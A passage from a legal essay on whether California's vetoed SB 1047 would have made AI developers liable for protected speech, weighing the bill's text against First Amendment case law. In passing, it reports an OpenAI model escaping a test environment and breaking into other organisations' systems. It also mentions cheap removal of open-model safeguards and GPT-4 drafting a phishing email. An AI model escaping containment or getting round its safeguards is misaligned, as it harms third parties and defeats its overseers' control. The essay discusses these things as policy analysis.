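# Developer liability for AI-enabled weapons and attacks under California's SB 1047: was it liability for speech?

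## What SB 1047 would have made developers answer for

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe, or "materially enable" someone else to cause one, such as a biological attack that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. California's Attorney General could have sued a developer that failed to take this care.

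Much of what such models produce is text, so a person who asks one how to build a weapon gets information back. Opponents have therefore argued that this kind of liability punishes speech, which the First Amendment protects. Defenders reply that helping someone commit a crime has never counted as protected speech, or that the bill only held AI companies to the care that other makers of dangerous things already owe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on it. Whether it would have been constitutional can only be predicted from other cases, and the prediction depends a good deal on what the bill's words covered.

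### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Senate passed an early version 32–1, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing. That committee replaced the bill's central definition. In August Wiener accepted many further changes to meet objections from industry and open-source developers. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it on 29 August. Wiener's office gave the votes as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

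Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for reasons unrelated to speech. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risk they posed, that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that strict standards would fall on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the First Amendment; the closest he came was crediting California's lead in AI partly to its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". The veto is therefore no evidence either way on the constitutional question.

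### Which developers, and what they had to do

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied only to developers of a "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also meant a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main threshold, so the bill was aimed at future models.

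The developer was whoever trained the model, and the developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software. A company that published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) would therefore have remained answerable for some of what other people did with them. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) put the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at less than $2.50, so a literal reading could have excluded copies altered this way. A court could have avoided that result by treating the original model as what enabled the harm, but this is a guess.

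The bill set out duties in stages. Before training a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity in place, build the ability to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After release, it had to undergo an outside audit and submit a statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

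Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Californians already owed it under a Civil Code rule that makes people responsible for injuries resulting from their "want of ordinary care or skill", which the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, listed as existing law. SB 1047 would have added four factors for judging an AI developer: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. All were "relevant but not conclusive", so following industry practice would have given a developer a good argument but would not have guaranteed that it met the standard.

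### The four critical harms

"Critical harm" was the term on which most of these duties turned. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- mass casualties that follow when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it;
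- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The word "instructions" appears only in the cyberattack item. The weapons item does not specify how the model must contribute, so either a written explanation to a user or an order for materials that an AI agent placed for the user could have counted. The item on autonomous conduct concerns a model's actions and has the least to do with speech.

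A model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The bill did not define "materially enabled", and sympathetic accounts explained it differently. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said a developer was not responsible if a malicious actor "could have just as easily" built a dangerous model from scratch and got no help from the developer's model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer, went further and predicted that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have done the harm without the developer's act. These tests could give different results. A model that saves a competent chemist three months has helped him materially in the everyday sense, but he might have finished without it. Legislators told courts to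 construe the act liberally, which favours the looser reading. However, courts usually prefer a narrow reading when a broad one would raise constitutional doubts, and that favours the stricter one.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The public-information exclusion removed harms enabled by information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from sources other than a covered model. The second removed harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially add to the software's ability to do harm. The third removed harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Only the public-information exclusion depended on the content of a model's output.

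### How a case would have run

Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill's safety duties. Employees could have sought an injunction if their employer punished or silenced them for reporting a danger, but victims of an attack would have had no claim under the act. Victims could still have sued for ordinary negligence, because the bill expressly preserved other law. The bill would also have voided any terms of service that shifted the liability from developers to customers.

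The Attorney General would first have had to prove a breach of one of the bill's duties, since a catastrophe alone was not a violation. He could then have asked for the remedies in section 22606. The heaviest fine, a civil penalty against a developer for breaching its safety duties, was available only for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", causes harm to property or theft, or "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

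"Critical harm" defined what the developer had to guard against. The penalty clause, which does not use that term, set how bad the result of a breach had to be before the state could fine the company. Suppose a developer skips its biological testing and releases a model that helps a man make a toxin, and the toxin kills one person. One death is not "mass casualties", so no critical harm has happened. But the developer has still failed to take reasonable care against a critical harm, and if that failure caused the death, the state can seek the penalty. Now suppose a developer tests thoroughly and installs safeguards as good as anyone's, but an ingenious attacker gets past them and kills thousands. That is a critical harm, but if the developer took reasonable care, there is no breach and no penalty. A chatbot's bad medical advice that killed a patient would normally have fallen outside the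 bill, since the main duties did not concern harm of that kind.

The cybersecurity duty covered unauthorised access and misuse generally, in light of whatever risks the model carried, so a developer whose carelessness let thieves take its weights might have owed a penalty even with no catastrophe in prospect. The penalty clause applied where the *violation* caused the harm, a tighter link than a model having "materially enabled" it. If a criminal had used the model to kill people, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's violation, and not just the model, led to the deaths, or else rely on the alternative of an imminent threat.

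The enrolled text of SB 1047, the version both houses sent to the Governor, did not require harm before the Attorney General could sue. It let the Attorney General bring an action "for a violation of this chapter", and the paragraph on injunctions and declaratory judgments (rulings that state what the law requires without ordering payment) had no condition about harm. That condition was in the separate penalty paragraph, and it referred to ordinary harm, not critical harm. Many accounts got this wrong. Brookings reported that, after an August amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic, the Attorney General could sue "only" once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, likewise described the amendments as taking away the power to sue for negligence before a catastrophe.

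The Attorney General could have sued before any injury, but only for some remedies. He could have asked a judge to stop a release or to declare a developer's protocol inadequate. Calvin, who was well placed to know what the sponsors intended, likewise said the amendment limited penalties and left injunctions to existing California law, under which a plaintiff must show a threat of irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". A developer that filed its paperwork late but endangered nobody would have faced few consequences.

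For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. For any later violation, it could reach 30 percent. The maximums were therefore $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run, about the smallest that could qualify, and $50 million and $150 million for a $500 million run. The bill had no rule for counting violations, so a court would have had to decide whether two breaches in one release counted as a first and a second violation.

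These ceilings did not limit monetary damages, which the bill authorized in a separate paragraph. The cyberattack category began at $500 million in damage, fifty times the penalty ceiling for a first violation on a $100 million training run. The bill also allowed punitive damages, under a section of the Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so carelessness alone would not have been enough. For a developer deciding how much lawful output to hold back, the damages would have mattered much more than the fines.

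### The version many critics were reading

Much of the criticism of SB 1047 dates from the spring and early summer of 2024, when the bill's central term was "hazardous capability". A covered model had a hazardous capability if it could be used to enable one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause without access". The table compares the April text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, with the June text from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the final text.

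| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's link to the harm | Capability "to be used to enable" it | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Help available elsewhere | Harm had to be "significantly more difficult" without the model | Excluded if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible" | Excluded if "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" |
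| Main standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Remedies that needed harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions, shutdown orders, damages | Injunctions, shutdown orders, damages | Civil penalties against developers |

The bottom row may explain the confusion about early suits. In the spring, the harm condition applied to injunctions but not to penalties. The August amendments reversed this.

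The change of definition matters more for the speech question. Under the April wording, a model could have a hazardous capability even if nobody had ever used it, or if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to rule out such capabilities before training, when there was nothing yet to test. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the complaint overstated, since developers who could not rule them out could still train the model with precautions. By August, the bill no longer included the procedure for ruling out hazardous capabilities.

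The old wording helped developers in one way, by making uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what a person would otherwise have, part of the definition of every harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped that wording because it might not have covered an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exempt only information people could find elsewhere, and the committee wrote an exemption for that alone. It conceded that the fix was imperfect, because AI companies would in effect inherit some of the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and because the information online might itself have come from another AI. The final text partly addressed the second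 problem by counting only sources other than covered models.

The strength of a free-speech objection from 2024 therefore depends partly on its date. The complaint that the bill made developers liable for repeating what is in a library was much weaker against the August text, which excluded most such information. But the amendments also added a rule specifically about information. To apply the exclusion, a court would have had to examine what a model told someone and whether that person could have learned it elsewhere.

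### Why the First Amendment reaches a damages suit

The First Amendment restrains only government, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also limits damages in private lawsuits. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The advertisement contained some factual errors, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Alabama's highest court found no constitutional problem because it regarded the suit as private action. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a state court exercises state power when it applies a state rule of law, whatever form that power takes. It added that the award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and that fear of such judgments could silence people as effectively as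 fear of prosecution.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the First Amendment applies to private tort suits because a court that enforces state tort law is exercising state power. That holding matters little for the Attorney General's suits under SB 1047, which the state itself would have brought, but it matters for the negligence suits that victims could have brought alongside them. Describing the bill as ordinary tort law therefore does not exempt it from the First Amendment. *Sullivan* does not make every tort that involves words unconstitutional, however. The Court limited libel awards to public officials by requiring a particular degree of fault, and how much fault the Constitution requires in other cases is a separate dispute.

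How strictly a court reviews a law that affects speech depends mainly on why the law affects it. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. Such laws usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and most fail. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's sign rules because they set different limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events. Other laws aim at something else and burden speech only incidentally. These face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden much more speech than it needs to. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because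 the government had a reason to protect draft cards that was unrelated to his message. A few kinds of speech, including speech integral to criminal conduct, fall largely outside both tests.

A statute worded as a rule about conduct can still restrict speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended a ban on "material support" to terrorist organisations as a rule about conduct. The challengers wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Court held that the ban applied to them because they would be communicating a message, so it used a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien*. It still upheld the ban, because the interest was national security and Congress had drafted the law with some care.

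SB 1047 could have survived or failed under these cases, depending on the suit. The bill covered models based on computing power and cost, and developers would have had to test, secure and guard them whatever opinions appeared in their output. If the Attorney General had sued over stolen weights, or over a model that broke into a water system by itself, the content of anyone's speech would have mattered little. A suit over a model that explained to a user how to culture a pathogen looks much more like *Humanitarian Law Project*, because the explanation itself would have caused the harm. The state's interest in preventing mass death is clearly compelling, so the argument there would have been about whether the law was narrowly tailored. An injunction before release would probably have been the hardest for the state to defend, if releasing a model counts as speech at all, because courts presume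 that orders stopping speech in advance are unconstitutional.

Legislators made the act severable, so that if a court found one provision or application invalid, the rest would stand. A ruling that California could not penalise a developer for a model's explanation of how to culture a pathogen would have left the duties on testing, stolen weights and autonomous attacks in force.

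## The objection: this is liability for providing information

Most people who opposed SB 1047 on First Amendment grounds in 2024 argued that computer code is speech, or that the bill was a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Few argued that the bill punished developers for giving people information. Other opponents objected that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models, but did not connect this to free speech.

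The argument about information combines the two complaints. Tyler Tone, who writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, set it out most fully in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026). He was writing about the wave of lawsuits against chatbot companies, so applying his argument to SB 1047 takes some extra steps.

### What opponents said in 2024

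Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, when the bill's rules still depended on a model's "hazardous capability". It complained that the bill targeted developers instead of the people who misused their models, and that developers would have to guard against dangers that appeared only after outside experts modified a model. It did not mention speech. A business coalition made a similar complaint in a May letter from SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, which objected to holding developers liable for failing to foresee and block "any harmful use of their models by others". On 6 September, with the final text before Newsom, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto partly because of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". By then the main standard was reasonable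 care, so culpability mattered.

Chamber of Progress claimed on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that the Supreme Court treats programming languages as protected speech and that the bill was a prior restraint on the creation of code. It cited *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, but neither case was about code. The Court struck down limits on indecent material online in *Reno* and a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown*.

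The page is undated, but the group was plainly working from an early version of the bill. The group objected that developers would have to certify to a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. The August amendments removed that division, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, along with the threat of perjury. The prior-restraint claim still had some force, because the final text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

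Will Rinehart, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argued against two versions of the bill on constitutional grounds. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (Rinehart, 2024), published on 14 May, quoted the spring text. In it he relied on John Villasenor of Brookings, who thought there was a good but untested argument that a company may use lawfully gathered data to train a model. He also cited *Bernstein* and *Junger*, two challenges to export controls on encryption in which appeals courts described source code as speech, though the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion.

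In *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*, from early September, Rinehart criticised the bill as passed and quoted its reasonable-care clause. He still thought the bill "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment". He singled out the shutdown requirement, or "killswitch", which he thought inherently raised a First Amendment question. He did not argue in either article that liability for a user's crime would punish information.

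Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron who had been Chamber of Progress's legal counsel, came closer. Her Techdirt article, *SB 1047*, appeared while the bill was on Newsom's desk. She described the reasonable-care standard, but also a "positive safety determination" before training, which legislators had already removed. Like Rinehart, she relied on *Bernstein* for a constitutional right to code. She also argued that generative AI services, much like social media platforms, are speech products because they process and produce expression. She objected that holding the original developer liable for other people's modifications contradicted the rules that limit online platforms' liability for third parties. These last two points together make up most of the information argument, but she did not combine them.

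The argument over whether code is speech doesn't address most of what SB 1047 would have penalised. If a developer owed a penalty because its model had helped someone make a toxin, the penalty would be for the information the model provided, whether or not the model's weights are speech.

### Dean Ball's phishing email

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, gave an example of how hard it is to foresee misuse. He first described it in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week Wiener introduced the bill. A hacker with poor English tells a model that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a professional email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and forges the sender's address. Ball tried the request on OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the email. He asked how a developer could "reasonably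 exclude" such misuse before training, as the first draft of the bill required, when the danger depended partly on how well the plant had secured its systems.

Chamber of Progress quoted a later version of Ball's example from the *Orange County Register*, in which the attacker is a skilled coder who writes all the malicious code and the model supplies only the email. Ball asked how the developer could know the intent behind "this seemingly innocuous piece of language", since a security trainer might want the same email to show staff what phishing looks like. He compared investigating the developer to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. He had in mind an investigation for perjury, which was no longer a risk under the final text.

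The example illustrates well why a developer may be unable to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. The request is dangerous only because of the hacker's purpose, so a developer determined to prevent this email would have to refuse real IT directors too. But it is a weaker example of liability for information. The hacker learns nothing from the email; he uses it to deceive the plant's staff, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Ball himself compared developers to manufacturers, using Ford and Apple's laptops as examples, rather than to publishers. A better test is a user who asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen and gets a correct answer, because the information itself makes the attack possible.

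### Information as speech

The objection starts with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on pharmacy records that showed which drugs individual doctors prescribed. The law restricted the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Court wrote that creating and spreading information is speech under the First Amendment. Objectors argue that if this holds for prescription records, it should also hold for a laboratory protocol, which, unlike those records, is written for someone to read.

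However, Vermont asked the Court in *Sorrell* for an exception for this sort of data, and the Court said it did not need to consider one because the law singled out particular content and speakers. The Court also decided only that Vermont had to justify its law under a demanding test and had failed to do so. Preventing mass casualties is a much stronger justification than making drug marketing less effective.

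Barthold (2026) applied the same principle to AI in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold argued that sweeping bans on expert advice from AI are content-based and fail strict scrutiny, leaving states only narrow room to act. SB 1047 listed no forbidden subjects, and a developer could have released a model that discussed virology, so the bill was not such a ban. But a suit over what a model told a user would still have depended on the content of the answer.

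### What a reader does with a book

Objectors also need a reason why the source of information should not be liable when someone uses it and people get hurt. Their main authority is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

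The plaintiffs first argued that the book was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a seller pays for injuries from a defect even if it took every possible care. The Ninth Circuit held that this rule was made for tangible things, such as tires and insecticides, and refused to extend it to ideas. The judges feared that people would stop writing about topics that could lead to injury, such as cutting trees or keeping bees. The plaintiffs offered to confine the rule to how-to books about dangerous activities, but the judges did not think anyone could draw that line.

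SB 1047 required reasonable care, so the plaintiffs' other main claim, negligence, matters more here. It failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The judges also rejected a duty to print a warning, since a publisher would have to check the facts to know what to warn about.

Tone cites many similar cases. Judges rejected negligence claims over a dangerous remedy in a nursing textbook and bad instructions in a metalsmithing manual. When a girl's family blamed her suicide on *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenager who kills herself, their lawyers tried to avoid these precedents by challenging Netflix's recommendation algorithm. The court replied, "Without the content, there would be no claim." Tone also cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's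 Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult in his right mind can judge another person's words for himself.

Tone concludes from these cases that developers should largely escape liability for a chatbot's words if the First Amendment would protect the same words in a book or from a stranger. He thinks self-censorship is a greater danger for developers than for newspapers, because an editor can read every sentence before printing it, while a developer cannot review a model's answers in advance and might block whole subjects instead.

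In all of these cases, the people harmed were the ones who relied on the words. Tone's main reason for protecting speakers is that people can weigh what they read and disregard it. But someone who dies in a nerve-gas attack never saw the instructions, so they had no chance to disregard them.

California's Supreme Court decided a closer case in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station encouraged teenage listeners to race after a travelling disc jockey for prize money. Two of them sped and caused a crash that killed someone who had not been listening, and the court upheld a verdict against the station for the death. It briefly rejected the First Amendment defence, reasoning that the Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it.

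Federal judges have read *Weirum* narrowly. The Ninth Circuit saw no resemblance between a publisher and a station that staged a live race. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), another case the objectors rely on, the Fifth Circuit treated the station's contest announcements as promotional speech that may have deserved only limited protection. These distinctions are reasonable, and an AI company that answers questions on any subject looks more like the publisher than the radio station. Still, in *Weirum*, California's own precedent on words that lead one person to kill another, the court held the speaker liable.

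*Winter* differs from the SB 1047 cases in other ways, and not all of them hurt the objectors:

- The mushroom guide was wrong, whereas the instructions that worried Wiener would be right. A publisher can avoid errors by checking facts, but a developer could avoid liability for correct instructions only by withholding the truth. The First Amendment usually protects true statements more than false ones, so this difference helps the objectors.
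- Putnam distributed someone else's words. A model composes its answer, and there is no separate author to sue. On the other hand, the developer does not see the answer before the user does.
- The judges were applying California tort law, under which courts decide whether a duty of care exists. They described the First Amendment's influence on that decision as a "gentle tug". SB 1047 would have created the duty by statute, so an objector would have to show that the Constitution forbids the duty, which is harder than showing that judges were wise not to invent it.

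### Incitement and instruction

The First Amendment strongly protects even speech that openly calls for crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had warned at a rally that his movement might take revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court threw out the conviction of an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he was not calling for imminent action.

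Objectors reason from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* that if a Klan leader may advocate violence, a developer cannot be held liable for its model's neutral explanation of chemistry. The explanation contains no advocacy, and an attack that takes months to prepare is not imminent. If *Brandenburg* were the test for every kind of harmful speech, the state would lose almost any case over providing information.

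The Fifth Circuit came close to applying it that way in *Herceg*. In 1981 *Hustler* printed an article about a dangerous sexual practice, with at least ten warnings that it could kill. A 14-year-old boy tried it and died, and a friend found him with the magazine open near his feet. A jury awarded the boy's mother $169,000 and the friend $13,000, on the theory that the article had incited him. The appeals court reversed because the article could not fairly be read as advocating the practice, let alone inciting it. The court also refused to let negligence replace incitement as a basis for liability, since a writer might then have to pay damages for an article about crack or hang-gliding. It also applied a rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a state cannot impose damages for a publication it could not make a crime.

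*Herceg* is useful to the objectors because the article gave details and the court still protected it. But the decision is narrow. The trial judge had dismissed the negligence claims before trial and the family did not appeal that ruling, so the Fifth Circuit reviewed only the incitement verdict. The court also doubted that *Brandenburg* suited a magazine article, since incitement cases usually concern speakers who arouse crowds. It allowed that the amount of detail might matter in another case, and noted that the practice in the article was simple enough for its name alone to roughly explain it, which is not true of making a biological weapon.

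Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because of how the family had argued the appeal. She thought *Brandenburg* was the wrong test and compared the article to a stick of dynamite in a child's hands. She would have allowed state tort liability for it, partly because she ranked pornography low among kinds of speech, and a chemistry explanation would probably rank higher.

*Brandenburg* is a poor fit for weapons instructions because it concerns speech that persuades people to commit crimes. Someone who asks a model how to culture a pathogen for an attack already has a reason to attack and lacks the ability. The imminence requirement also makes less sense for instructions. If a speech urges violence next year, other people have time to argue against it, but a correct protocol stays just as useful to someone who has already decided to kill. The rule from *Sullivan* protects a developer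 only where the state could not make the same help a crime.

### The user's right to receive information

The objection can stand even if a model, as a machine, has no constitutional rights. In "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson agreed that AI programs have no rights of their own, but argued that the First Amendment should still protect their output. They based this partly on the rights of the companies that create the programs, but mainly on the rights of users, who want to read the output and use it in their own speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, took a similar view, writing that restrictions on AI may raise serious First Amendment issues if they affect human speakers or listeners.

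The Supreme Court has protected listeners even when the speaker may have no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a federal law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court found the burden on Americans who might want to read the material sufficient to strike down the law, and did not ask whether foreign governments had a right to send it.

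The argument had some success in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case over a 14-year-old's suicide. Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, though she was not prepared to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised her for then turning to platforms' editorial choices, when the case was about what users may receive. FIRE warned that if AI output is not speech, plaintiffs will be able to win damages for the spread of ideas, which courts have refused to allow against other media.

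A person who wants a protocol in order to kill people has a weak claim to receive it. The users whose rights matter most for SB 1047 are the students, doctors and chemists whom a developer would refuse because it could not tell them apart from attackers. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* described the constitutional injury as falling partly on "the user who is denied information she sought". The listeners' argument therefore depends on how much lawful information a developer would withhold to avoid liability.

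The right to receive information does not extend to speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, published two days before the veto, wrote that AI output probably has the same protection as human writing, but that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, likewise wrote that the question is what a regulation seeks to do and how its enforcement would affect speech. If weapons instructions fall under one of the exceptions, listeners have no First Amendment right to receive them, but the listeners' argument still counts against a law that makes developers withhold much other information.

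### How far Tone takes the argument

Tone accepts that developers can sometimes be liable. He contrasts a book of generic bomb-making instructions with instructions to the terrorist group ISIS for blowing up a particular building in Washington. He also contrasts a stranger who explains in general how people commit a crime with one who hears about a planned bank robbery, coaches the robber through it and suggests where to hide the money. Courts may allow liability for the targeted instructions and the coaching. Tone also accepts that ordinary tort law can govern AI agents that act in the world, such as the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Because one model can both answer questions and act, he wants courts to ask in each case whether liability is for the model's expression or its actions.

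Tone sees two obstacles to liability even for coaching and targeted help. A company that releases a general-purpose model has much less reason to foresee a particular bombing than whoever wrote the ISIS guide, even if a user could get the same information from both. And before imposing a duty of care, California courts must consider its consequences for the community, which he thinks should include the loss of useful speech. Repeated warnings that a model was helping people do wrong might make the harm foreseeable, he says, but would not overcome the First Amendment objection to creating the duty.

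Tone's distinction between generic and targeted help works well for a bombing, where the choice of building matters a great deal, but badly for a biological weapon, where the difficult steps of obtaining, growing and spreading the pathogen are general. Under his test, a complete and correct protocol that named no target would count as generic and get the most protection, though it might be the most dangerous thing a model could write. SB 1047's weapons item was mainly aimed at that kind of output.

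Foreseeability would also have been easier to prove under SB 1047 than in the lawsuits Tone discusses, because the bill required developers to assess a model before releasing it. A company whose own tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon could not say that such misuse was unforeseeable, even if it did not know which user would attempt it.

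## The first defence: helping someone build a weapon is aiding a crime

A chemist who tells a friend how to make nerve gas, knowing that the friend plans to release it on a train, has helped commit murder. No court would excuse him on the ground that he only talked. Defenders of SB 1047 argue that if the law can punish the chemist, it can also hold a company responsible when its model gives the same help.

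Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, applied this argument to the bill's spring text in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (June 2024), though they disagreed on whether the bill was good policy. Their main argument, however, was that a model's weights and output are not any human's expression. No person writes the weights or can read them, and a general-purpose model produces endless statements that its makers never thought of. They concluded that courts should review the bill under a fairly lenient test, often intermediate scrutiny.

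Salib and colleagues added the argument about crime at the end, in case a court found some expression in the weights or output. The Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on speech integral to criminal conduct and on speech that materially assists foreign terrorists, and they thought that the capabilities covered by SB 1047 "would almost certainly fall into one of those categories". They did not go through the cases, which show that a state can sometimes punish people for giving true information. But the defendants in those cases intended or knew much more than a careless AI company would.

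### Words as part of a crime

The category of speech integral to criminal conduct comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice drivers in Kansas City wanted the city's independent ice peddlers to join, so it asked wholesalers to stop selling to peddlers who refused. Empire was the only wholesaler that would not agree, and the union picketed its plant. Union truck drivers refused to cross the picket line, and Empire lost 85 percent of its business. The agreement the union wanted would have been a crime under Missouri's law against restraint of trade.

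The picketers said they were only publicising the truth about a labour dispute. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an injunction against them. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that their immediate purpose was to make Empire break the law, and that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even if people carry it out partly "by means of language".

*Giboney* would be a dangerous precedent if it let a state treat any speech as "integral to criminal conduct" simply by outlawing it. Volokh warned against that reading in a 2016 article, arguing that the speech must help to bring about some other crime. SB 1047 passes this test, because mass murder with a pathogen is already a crime under other laws, and a model that supplied the protocol would have helped to bring it about. But the comparison with *Giboney* fails on the question of purpose. The picketers wanted Empire to break the law, whereas an AI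 company doesn't want its customers to kill anyone.

Courts have applied the same principle to written instructions. *United States v. Barnett* (1982), a Ninth Circuit dispute over a search warrant, involved a man who sold instructions by mail for making the drug PCP. The government argued that he had aided a customer's attempt to make it. The court held that the First Amendment is no defence for someone who uses words to carry out an illegal purpose.

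### The hit-man manual

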